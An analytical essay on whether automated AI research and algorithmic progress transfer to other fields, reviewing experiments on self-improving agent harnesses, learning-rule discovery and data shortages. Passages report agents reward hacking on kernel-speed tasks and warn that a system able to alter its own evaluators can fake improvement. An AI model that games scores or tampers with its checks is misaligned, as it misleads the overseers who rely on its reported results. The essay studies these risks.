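The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, most algorithmic progress came from two ideas whose benefits grew as developers spent more on computation. However, the estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold estimate, noted that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its trends across five orders of magnitude, and said he didn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

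If the result holds up, architectural improvements would give smaller gains in fields that train small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, a decade of algorithmic progress might improve efficiency only about 20-fold, less than chips improved over the same time. Fields without much data tend to train small models, so they might gain 20-fold where language models gained thousands-fold.

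The other consequence is that a field can switch to transformers only once. Models seem to gain efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, because the gap widens as developers scale up, but the same models might show no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary transformer. Robotics and image recognition already use transformers widely, so language research cannot give them that 352-fold gain again, and a similar gain would require a new discovery.

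Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that gains come mainly from data. The language model Qwen3 (2025) has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast numbers of artificial mathematics, coding and multiple-choice problems. He compares Qwen3 to a child raised solely to pass one exam. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't offer detailed evidence, but he proposes an experiment that would test old and new training methods on both old and new data.

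In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained models using combinations of model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, and the two together reduced it about 15-fold. Most of the effects added up, so a newer recipe helped about as much with old data as with new.

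Gundlach and colleagues credit data with much less, but the two studies use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, which better training data tends to improve less than it improves scores on the tests people care about. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

Both experiments also used small models. Patel and Han warn that large models may need less careful filtering, since they have room to learn from mediocre text too. They add that much of the value of recipe research comes from making larger training runs possible, which efficiency measures do not capture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a form of attention, found in 2019, that needed much less memory and so let models take in longer inputs. It performed slightly worse, but later designs recovered most of the loss. This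 work might barely register as saved computation, but it could help in any field with long documents, including law.

Ho thinks better data and the scaling of a few architectural ideas both matter, but he isn't sure they fully explain the rate of progress. He thinks data better explains the past year's progress, when capabilities improved without much growth in training computation.

### Why data gains spread less

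Architecture affects how a model learns from any example, while a better dataset changes which examples it learns from. If a developer replaces a million careless web pages with a million worked algebra problems, the model will get better at algebra, and possibly at other subjects that require similar reasoning. But it will gain no new information about contract law, and it may miss some that the removed pages contained.

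Patel and Han found a striking case. The Pile is a collection of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code. Models trained on it did much worse in their tests than models trained on an older and far smaller collection, made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han think that little of the specialised material helped with general multiple-choice questions. If they had tested legal knowledge, the ranking might well have been different. A dataset is better or worse only for some purpose, and developers usually choose purposes that they can measure. (The Pile's exact score is uncertain because they had to extrapolate it.)

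Reinforcement learning environments are narrower still. Millidge notes that companies pay doctors and scientists to write problems, and that they build exact replicas of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for models to practise on. The same algorithm can learn from these environments and from coding tasks, so it is as portable as AlphaZero's, but a replica of a booking site mostly teaches a model to make bookings. Millidge took the need for this work as a reason to expect general AI slightly later, because a system that could learn in a truly general way would not need experts to cover each skill by hand.

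Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can look like rapid progress too. Ho mentions DistilBERT, a language model from 2019 that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. But distillation can only pass on abilities the larger model already has. A laboratory could use it to make its automated researcher much cheaper without making any model better at persuasion.

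Data and architecture differ only in degree in how well their gains carry over between fields. Cleaning up web text improves a model at a wide range of things, and a cheaper automated researcher can do more work on other fields. The procedure for choosing data can also be reused in another field, even if the data cannot. For example, one popular technique trains a small model to predict which documents will improve a larger one, and the same idea could be used to sort engineering drawings or recordings of sales calls. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. If so, AI could speed up data work a great deal. But someone would have to direct that work at each field, collect raw material and have a reliable test, so these gains would come from redirected research.

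By a rough estimate from Patel and Han's figures, a field that borrowed every improvement in the recipe from 2019 to 2025, but whose data stayed the same, would have gained 3.7-fold instead of 15-fold. The real number for any field could be higher or lower, since a gain measured on English multiple-choice tests may not hold for robot movements or protein structures.

### Returns to research in different fields

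Another way to compare fields is by how quickly each one improves for the research that goes into it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimated that better algorithms for recognising images had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, close to Epoch AI's figure of eight months for language models. OpenAI's 44-fold gain over seven years, also for image recognition, works out at a doubling every 16 months. The two estimates for image recognition therefore differ from each other by more than the nine-month estimate differs from the one for language models.

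Epoch AI's researchers have estimated r, the returns to research, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate is above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, in all three fields, and is highest for language models. But the ranges are wide, overlap and include values below 1, so it is unclear whether returns are higher in one of these fields than in another.

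The estimates compare growth in a field's software efficiency with growth in the number of papers about it. This comparison goes wrong when a field borrows ideas from another. For example, transformers contain residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers and make very deep networks trainable. These connections owe a lot to research on image recognition, which a count of language papers leaves out. A count of vision papers likewise leaves out the work that went into the transformer, which many vision models now use.

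Suppose a field's efficiency doubled four times while the research published in that field doubled three times. Its r seems to be 4/3. But if two of the four efficiency doublings came from methods borrowed from other fields, the field's own research produced only two, and its r would be 2/3. Automated researchers working only in that field, without outside ideas, would then see progress slow. The estimate of 4/3 can also be too low, because if the borrowed research grew more slowly than the field's own, the total relevant research doubled fewer than three times for the same gain, and r for the combined effort would be higher.

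This problem makes the estimates less reliable, but it is also some of the best evidence that methods carry over, because borrowing could not distort the figures much if fields rarely borrowed anything useful. Ho also points out that the models treat all software progress as the product of research, when some of it came from training larger models. Correcting for this would lower r, but r would rise if, as he believes, software has recently improved faster than people assumed.

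Evidence from computer science more broadly suggests that progress also depends on the problem. Forethought describes an analysis of many families of algorithms over several decades. Close to half had essentially no gain in efficiency on large problems, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter took less than a year to double. These algorithms solve well-defined computing problems and differ a lot from methods for training neural networks, but researchers had good reason to improve all of them and often could not.

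## Experiments on whether automated improvements transfer

Researchers have begun to test whether improvements that AI systems found in one setting also work in others. They have tested three kinds of improvement. A harness, the software around a model, needs no new training. A learning rule determines how a network's parameters change in response to experience, so using it in a new field means training a new network. A general search procedure proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, and it needs a new scorer for each problem. Success in transferring one kind is weak evidence that the others will transfer.

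### A learning rule discovered on Atari games

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts an agent using equations that researchers found by trial and error. *disco rl*, a summary of a *Nature* article by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes how they replaced these equations with a neural network. This meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for what the agent should do and predict.

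The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from it, each in its own game. The software measures the agents' performance, estimates which small changes to the meta-network would have improved it, and makes those changes. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

The researchers first ran the process on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. To see whether it worked elsewhere, they used it to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in the discovery. They then repeated the discovery on all 103 games and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which differ radically from the earlier games in what the agent sees and can do.

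Oh and colleagues report that the rules outperformed or were competitive with the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks. "Competitive" can include narrow losses, so the rules may not have won on every benchmark. The rules improved as the researchers added more games to the discovery process. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery.

As with AlphaZero, only the learning method carried over. *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, describes the usual test, in which the new agents start from scratch. An agent for NetHack therefore benefits from the better learning method developed on Atari, but not from what earlier agents learned about Atari itself.

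The idea predates the *Nature* article. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) discovered a learning rule using only toy environments, and were surprised that agents trained with it could play Atari games reasonably well.

Language models can also search for learning algorithms by editing code. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes four programs, each evolved on a different simulated walking task and then tested on nine tasks, with three runs per test. Fixed formulas that compress large input numbers carried over perfectly, but running statistics, which rescale inputs using what the agent has seen so far, did not, possibly because they depend on details of the original task. All nine tasks involved simulated movement. Each original task also supplied only one program, so the results can't separate the effect of the task from the quality of that program.

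*Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports an experiment that more closely matches AI research. It used an automated search to change how a 3-billion-parameter coding model learns from reinforcement, altering the loss function and the rules for filtering practice attempts. The researchers selected changes using 423 coding problems and tested the resulting models on 632 others. The best candidate solved 23.10% (± 0.32) of the test problems, against 22.94% (± 0.16) for a comparison method. The difference is about one problem, even though both sets came from the same benchmark.

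### AlphaEvolve and general search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a general search procedure built around language models. A model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer evaluates each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. People have to write the scorer for each new problem.

Researchers have used AlphaEvolve on open problems in mathematics and on GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on AI chips. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes its use on learning algorithms for games such as poker, in which players have incomplete information. AlphaEvolve found a new version of a method in which a program repeatedly shifts towards the moves that would have done better in earlier rounds. The new version outperformed the leading existing methods.

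These applications show that one procedure can be useful for many kinds of problem, as AlphaZero's training cycle was for three games, but not that progress on one problem improves the search on another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that people still largely design the procedures behind such systems by hand. A search that finds a better poker algorithm is no better at finding kernels afterwards. A faster kernel does help elsewhere, by reducing computing time for any model that uses it, but it doesn't improve the search procedure.

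How well AlphaEvolve transfers can't be summarized in a single figure, because each problem has its own score. Researchers are also more likely to publish results on the problems where it succeeded. It matters for spillover mainly because researchers can redirect it with little effort to any problem for which someone can write a reliable scorer.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The most direct tests of whether self-improvement carries over have been on harnesses. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The system keeps an archive of working versions and, in each round, picks some to write modified copies of themselves, favouring those that score well and have produced few successors. The underlying language model never changes.

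Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a machine learning paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot during training. On papers it had not seen, the system's score rose from 0 to 0.710 (95% interval 0.590 to 0.750), compared with 0.630 for an existing reviewing agent. The first version scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

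They then gave the evolved agents a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. An agent scored well if its grades matched those of human experts. In one test, the meta agent had 50 rounds to improve the task agent but could not change itself. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0 over five runs (interval 0.0 to 0.130), while the transferred agents gained 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630).

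Nearly all of this benefit came from the meta agent. Transferring it alone produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent produced 0.100, with an interval from 0 to 0.560. Skill at reviewing papers therefore helped little with grading mathematics, but the procedure for improving an agent carried over. During the earlier runs, the meta agent had added a log of past scores and a memory for lessons. One note recorded that a version had judged papers too harshly, and a later one that the correction had gone too far. Such records would help with almost any scored task.

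The advantage mostly disappeared when the agents had more time. In a 200-round test where the meta agents could rewrite themselves, the transferred agents scored 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720) and agents starting from scratch scored 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680), a difference that was not statistically significant. The agents starting from scratch had time to develop useful methods of their own, so the experiments give much stronger evidence that transfer provides a faster start than that it raises the final level. As in paper review, the initial agents failed at mathematics grading because of the format. Much of the gain in the shorter test may therefore come from fixing the format and writing sensible instructions, since the underlying model presumably knew the mathematics already.

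Srikanth and colleagues applied self-improvement to AI research with AIDE², which rewrites the harness of an agent that revises code to raise its score. Over eight days, an outer agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 99 rewrites. An inner agent running Gemini 3 Flash tried each one, with the same budget, on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. The system accepted only the seven rewrites that beat the current best on scores hidden from the inner agent.

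They used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection to test the starting harness, the final harness, and one that the company's staff had developed over two years. The table gives the scores and standard errors. Each benchmark has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Final harness | Staff-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
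| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final harness improved on the starting one everywhere, but on two of the benchmarks it was only about level with the staff-built one. The weather result is the most interesting for spillover because the selection tasks included nothing like it, but it rests on a single task with three attempts. The final harness succeeded in all three, while the starting and staff-built harnesses each found a comparable solution at most once, so the final harness mainly made success more reliable. The subject was new, but the task was still a familiar kind of work, improving code against an automatic score.

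The changes to the harness were fairly general. The starting version always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final version kept several strategies going and worked from a short summary. On two benchmarks, its prompts were about a fiftieth as long as the starting version's by the end of a run. Both changes would help with any long search for a better program.

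Srikanth and colleagues also tested the old and new harnesses with three stronger models. On ALE-Bench, the new harness improved all three models' scores. Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness scored 1858 ± 22, higher than the stronger Claude Fable 5 with the old one (1796 ± 24). On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and Fable 5's score barely changed. A strong model may already do much of what a better harness would do for it, though one comparison isn't enough to establish this. Part of the gain on ALE-Bench may also come from preventing runs from ending early, since 48 runs with the old harness stopped when their prompts became too long for the model.

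A reduction in reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving the intended result, also carried over. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to write faster kernels and then checked whether the speed-up survived inside a real training program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% (roughly 21 to 12 of 38 cases), although the selection process had never measured it. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain.

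An automated research loop speeds up only if what it produces is better at running the loop. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using a harness from midway through the run as the outer agent and comparing it with the staff-built harness used before. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. They consider the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much.

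### Gains that reverse in another science

A harness can also learn habits from experience that make it perform worse on other tasks. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four self-improving systems, including Hyperagents, on analysing scientific data. The researchers let each system practise on tasks from physics, chemistry, life sciences, or earth and space sciences, then froze it. They compared each system's original and practised versions on 20 new modelling tasks, five from each science. All four systems used the same language model, with fixed parameters.

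The table shows the average percentage change in score across all 20 tasks after practice in a single science.

| System | Physics | Life sciences | Earth and space | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | +0.39 | +1.44 | +0.75 | +2.24 |
| SIA-H | −0.46 | −0.68 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Hyperagents | +1.68 | −2.48 | −0.30 | −1.61 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | +1.15 | +2.62 | −0.37 | +1.18 |

Xu and colleagues also had each system practise on modelling tasks from all four sciences, and separately on shorter data-analysis tasks. Half of the 24 resulting versions did worse overall than the systems they started from, and all 24 did worse on at least 8 of the 20 test tasks.

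All 24 overall changes are small enough to be noise. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, which reflect only variation between repeated runs, each change is less than twice its standard error. EvoScientist improved in all six conditions and SIA-H declined in all six, but this pattern could also be due to chance. Each system's six results are compared with the same starting score, so a score that was too low by chance would make all six look like improvements, and one that was too high would make all six look like declines.

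Hyperagents learned a rule to choose the simplest solution when several perform almost equally well, because overfitting had made some solutions look better than they were. On a new task, predicting the flow of carbon dioxide from weather data, this rule led two of the three runs to submit a historical average that ignored the weather. All three runs scored lower than every run from before the practice.

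EvoScientist learned to write a separate program to check its numbers before submitting them. In a task on crack growth, this exposed a bug, and the corrected answer beat all earlier attempts. In another task, on reconstructing missing parts of infrared spectra, the checks passed but the results were worse than before because the system had chosen a poor model. Checking calculations is useful in every science, but it doesn't help a system choose which theory to use.

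Practice in one science sometimes improved results in another science more than in the one practised. After practising on chemistry, EvoScientist improved by 7.28% on physics tasks and only 0.21% on chemistry tasks. It had learned to test its models the way the task would score them. For two physics problems that required predictions beyond the observed range, it practised such predictions on the data it had.

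*RecurSciBench* doesn't contradict the more favourable results in *Hyperagents*. It gave the Hyperagents system only four rounds of improvement, compared with 100 in the original experiment, and used a different language model. It also tested whether a frozen version of the system was immediately better at new tasks, whereas *Hyperagents* found the clearest transfer in the system's ability to keep improving. A company with automated researchers would probably let them practise in the new field, so the *Hyperagents* test may be closer to redirected research and the *RecurSciBench* test closer to skill transfer.

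### What a test of the whole loop would have to hold out

None of these experiments trained a new frontier model and gave it the next round of research. The harness experiments left the language model unchanged. Oh and colleagues trained game-playing agents, and the search in *Discovered, Not Designed* retrained a small model for 50 steps. The experiments therefore can't show whether a frontier model that AI helped to build would be better at hacking or persuasion.

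*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) gives a simple measure that a larger experiment could use:

transfer = performance on unseen tasks after k rounds of improvement − performance on the same tasks before any

Both measurements have to use the same resources. The paper also calls for controls for near-copies of the test tasks, prompts written for a particular benchmark, and extra computation when the system answers.

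To test for spillover, experimenters would have to hold out a whole field, such as persuasion, and not just individual tasks. They would have to keep practice environments and specially commissioned data about persuasion out of the new model's training. They would also have to hide persuasion scores from everyone choosing the training recipe, including the AI agents, because picking the recipe with the best persuasion score is a form of research on persuasion. This kind of selection has a large effect. In the AIDE² runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the scores the agent could see, but not on the hidden ones.

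The experiment would need to compare the new model with one trained using the old recipe and the same amount of computation, since a larger training run could improve persuasion on its own. Both models should use the same harness in the final tests. The judges would also have to be independent of the automated research loop, because a system that can change its own evaluators can appear to improve when it hasn't.

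Suppose the new model beat the comparison model by 20 points on AI research and 5 points on persuasion. The 5 points would be spillover from both skill transfer and method transfer. To separate them, the experimenters could train another model with the new architecture and optimiser but without the practice at AI research. To measure redirected research, they could train another version whose automated researchers were free to work on persuasion. If that version gained 25 points on persuasion, most of the improvement would come from redirection.

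Pre-training is harder to control. Web text is full of arguments, advertisements and sales advice, so any ordinary language model has already been trained on some persuasive text. The experimenters could use the same text for every model, but this would rule out improvements in choosing data, which may be a large part of what automated researchers contribute. They could instead let the agents choose the text, as long as the agents judged it only by its effect on AI research.

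*Discovery Foundation Models* recommends reporting transfer as a curve over many rounds. In the AI research loop, this would mean training several generations of models, each with its comparison models. Using small models would make this practical, but the results might not hold for frontier models. A single generation could show that some gains transfer, but it would take several to learn whether persuasion improves as fast as AI research ability or falls further behind each time.

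## The shortage of data and feedback outside software

If a company moved some of its automated researchers from language models to negotiation, drug development or military planning, they could bring better training methods, but they would also need examples of the new work, a way to tell good work from bad, and enough attempts to learn from. These are easy to get in software. People who expect redirected research to go slowly mostly doubt that automated researchers could get them for other fields from inside a data centre.

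Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects that an isolated AI improving itself against tests would seem to approach superintelligence while mostly learning to do well on the tests. He doesn't think it would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

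1. Getting good at most things takes practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency can't make up for this, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist at all.
4. Simulation can't make up for it either. Automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some data come into being only when people with unknown preferences make choices.
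5. Therefore the data needed for superhuman ability in most fields other than coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies recreating parts of the economy themselves.

Reed's conclusion is about speed. He thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. So for his argument to work, the data must stay missing for a long time after automated researchers start trying to get them.

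### Practice and records of work

Reed bases his claim that skill needs practice partly on the uneven abilities of AI systems. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law. He also points to how companies improve their models. Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning environments, says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a frontier model. Reed argues that if practice generalised well, AI companies would have shown this by now and would not need to work on one failure at a time.

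The experiments on skill transfer suggest that he is partly right, since mostly working habits carried over, and knowledge of a new field would have to come from somewhere else. Mechanize's account is weaker evidence, since the company sells environments and so has reason to stress how much care each one takes. It also describes a week of human work, which an automated engineer might do in an hour.

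Reed's claim about missing data depends on the difference between describing a task and doing it. The internet holds plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion, and Claude can write convincingly about the game, but Reed says it isn't great at playing it. He compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Coding is different because the text of a program is the finished product. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to their current coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most kinds of work are in that position today.

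This thought experiment is useful, but the comparison fits some kinds of work much better than others. A contract or a court filing is also text, and Reed himself makes an exception for some legal, marketing and communications work, which AI companies can practise on as their own customers. In other fields, the data are missing for different reasons, which call for different remedies. An insurer keeps its claims records private, so an AI company could license them, perhaps within months. Nobody writes down how a good site manager spends her day, so someone would have to start recording it, and Reed mentions that a company could pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Of these examples, the claim that the data do not exist is fully true only of customers' reactions to a product that no one has launched, which nobody can yet record.

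Reed gives the example of drones, where he is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He accepts that current AI could help engineers design drones better and faster, but he doubts that a much later model could produce a superior design by itself, without advice from the front line and without seeing its first prototypes crash. If he is right, the owners of such data have more bargaining power than most of them realise.

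The argument gives little reassurance about hacking, where automated researchers could make their own practice data by attacking copies of real software.

### Learning a new task from little data

In the third step, Reed takes a side on sample efficiency, one of the two points disputed at the CSET workshop. Toner and colleagues explain that highly general abilities might follow quickly if the systems that automate AI R&D also learn new tasks from few examples.

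Reed argues that better sample efficiency won't help where there is no data, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. But a person starting a new job often has no data about that job either, and produces it by doing the work, noticing what goes wrong and asking colleagues. An AI that learned as well as a person would also have to enter the field, as Reed says, but it might need only a few weeks there. Reed's third step therefore supports the claim that AI systems must be deployed, but it provides very little evidence about how long the deployment must last.

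People seem to learn new things from very little experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay, argues that the teenager brings nearly two decades of earlier learning to the first lesson. On this account, the driving lessons resemble the short fine-tuning that follows a model's pre-training. Supporters of this view also cite an experiment in which a program with hand-built notions of objects, physics, agents and goals learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people. The program did not use deep learning, however, so the experiment shows that good prior knowledge helps, but not that today's models have acquired it.

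Critics say earlier learning can't be the whole explanation, because a model that has already read much of the internet still needs a great deal of material for each additional skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks it is unclear whether the sample efficiency of training has improved much in the last few years, and attributes more of the progress to wider and better data. That agrees with the studies that credit data for most recent algorithmic progress.

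Learning within a single session, by contrast, has improved very fast. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system learns in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of the environments. The table shows frontier models' best scores on the foundation's semi-private set, taken from its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and its later reports on individual models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
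|---|---|---|
| March, at release | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April, in a revised paper | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| 3 September, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The two September scores come from the same model on the same day. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation uses its result for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's context, the record of the session that the model can draw on. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore came from the software around the model. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

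Most of this rise came after Reed published his essay in May, and it counts against any suggestion that AI systems can't cope with a situation they haven't practised. It is weaker evidence about drug development or negotiation, because the environments run on a computer and respond immediately. Developers can also build many similar environments for training, so some of the gain could come from practice at this general type of puzzle. The difference between the harnesses suggests that part of what limits a model's learning is how it keeps track of a long session. Automated researchers could work on that without data from other fields.

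ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure whether a model retains what it learned. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel contrasts learning in a session, where the model stores what it reads in temporary working memory, with training, which changes its parameters. In his example, the working memory of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B grows by 320 kilobytes for every token it reads, while training on 15 trillion tokens left about 0.075 bits per token in its parameters, around 35 million times less. Keeping years of work for thousands of customers in working memory would be impractical. But moving the lessons into the parameters currently means giving up the efficiency of learning in a session, because each training update teaches so little. Patel says the successful products that learn continuously from their users have had to learn the same thing from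 all of them. One such product, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a similar weakness. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a long attempt that ends in a single pass or fail gives very little information for the computation spent. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took a minute or a week. In software, a company can pay for more attempts, but if each attempt requires a real client or patient, even an unlimited computing budget would not be enough.

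### Building the practice inside the data centre

The obvious remedy is to have automated researchers build practice environments in bulk, as the employee at the CSET workshop was already doing when he generated a thousand of them. Patel's explanation of why AI was slow to learn to use ordinary computer programs shows the promise and limits of this approach. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, but developers can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. With a coding task, they can give a thousand agents identical copies of the files. Patel calls a task "grindable" if a model can repeat it many times, in parallel, in a simulator that always starts from the same point.

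People have therefore been making copies of common websites and applications by hand. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI is good enough at coding to build faithful copies itself, and notes that rebuilding a complex application would also be good coding practice. This would be a clear case of redirected research working well, because gains in programming would produce simulators that build skill at a different kind of work.

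He doesn't expect the same for winning court cases, building a business or helping a candidate win an election. An attempt can take months or years and depends on people outside the data centre. Nobody can rerun an election with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

Better reinforcement learning environments may not bring a sudden jump in capability, even where they are easy to build. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* calls it unlikely that companies have so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments and that good ones would quickly produce much more capable models. The essay is about software engineering, where environments are easier to build than in almost any other field, so the doubt should apply at least as much elsewhere.

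An automated researcher also needs to know whether its simulated practice is working. Reed cites the finding that maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill. Automatic grading could be even less reliable for a model learning to run a restaurant, since success depends on customers and is harder to express as a set of tests.

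A similar dispute followed Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued against a rapid intelligence explosion. One reader, who thinks a rapid explosion driven by software alone is likely, understood Lambert to be arguing in part that real-world fields will be hard. The reader replied mainly that superhuman AI researchers could solve the problem even if it would have taken people a long time. For work that is difficult to check, the reader hoped that developers would find ways to check more of it and that skills learned on checkable tasks would generalise. For example, a company could reward a model for research ideas that improve a small AI system, or train it to forecast the results of training runs.

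These suggestions are good for teaching judgement in AI research, where every experiment produces a measurement. Teaching judgement in diplomacy would require a comparable record of decisions and results, and few diplomatic decisions have a clear result. The reader acknowledged that gathering data might be the slow part, but thought superhuman programmers could still speed it up substantially. The speedup would probably be smaller than for ordinary experiments, the reader thought, and would be greatest when the data did not have to come from people.

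Lambert replied that they differed on very basic assumptions. He doubted that progress in the areas where models were improving would make them better at scientific reasoning and intuition. Another reader said that the world was too complicated for a single approach to conquer quickly, and cited self-driving cars, warehouse automation and cancer research. None of them had evidence that could settle the matter. The time people took to gather data for self-driving cars and handle rare situations doesn't show how long millions of fast automated engineers would take, though they too would need cars on roads.

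Reed's more speculative objection to simulation comes from economics. He associates it with Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread across many people and revealed by their actions. Millions of people decide whether a new product is good by buying it or ignoring it. A simulator would have to contain their preferences, but Reed suspects that this information doesn't exist until the product is on sale. If he is right, extra intelligence would not improve the simulator.

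Reed's claim seems true of particular cases but too strong as a general rule. People's past choices reveal a lot about their next ones, and a simulator can be useful for training without being exact, as long as some real trials correct it. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes him about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks preparing, and his plans usually fail within minutes because the other players do things he didn't foresee. But the game has complete rules, so copies of an AI could play it against one another thousands of times, as AlphaZero did with chess. The AI might then need only a few games to adjust to Reed's friends. An election or a new market would support his argument better, because nobody can write down its rules.

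There is some evidence that a system can learn a lot from a small amount of real experience if it also builds its own simulator. EfficientZero, a game-playing program that followed AlphaZero, would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game if each had two hours to play it. For every step in the real game, the program plays out dozens of imagined ones. Patel suggests that language models might eventually do something similar, which he calls dreaming. The model would watch a customer's work, write practice environments that imitate it, and train on them using a large amount of computation. He describes this as much more speculative than the rest of his essay, because the world is far harder to simulate than a game. Dreaming would reduce the real experience a system needs, but the system would still need some to make its simulation accurate.

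### Sending the learner out to work

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI companies' plans are inconsistent. The companies pay suppliers to build environments in which models practise using web browsers and making financial models in Excel. He says this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use before starting work, and that if models won't soon learn that way, artificial general intelligence isn't close. He makes the same argument about robots, because people need very little practice to operate existing ones remotely.

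Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why human workers are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training procedure for the way her laboratory prepares slides, and then another for the next small task.

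A common answer is that pre-built practice tasks only have to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and copies of that researcher can then invent a better way to learn. AI 2027 relies on something like this in its argument from data efficiency. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

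Automated researchers that learn slowly could still design algorithms that learn quickly, as long as they could test many of them. A designer does not need the ability it designs. Chalmers gives the example of an unhappy designer of happy systems, and the people who built AlphaZero could not have beaten it at Go. Slow learners would have more difficulty if inventing such an algorithm required judgement that comes only from long experience.

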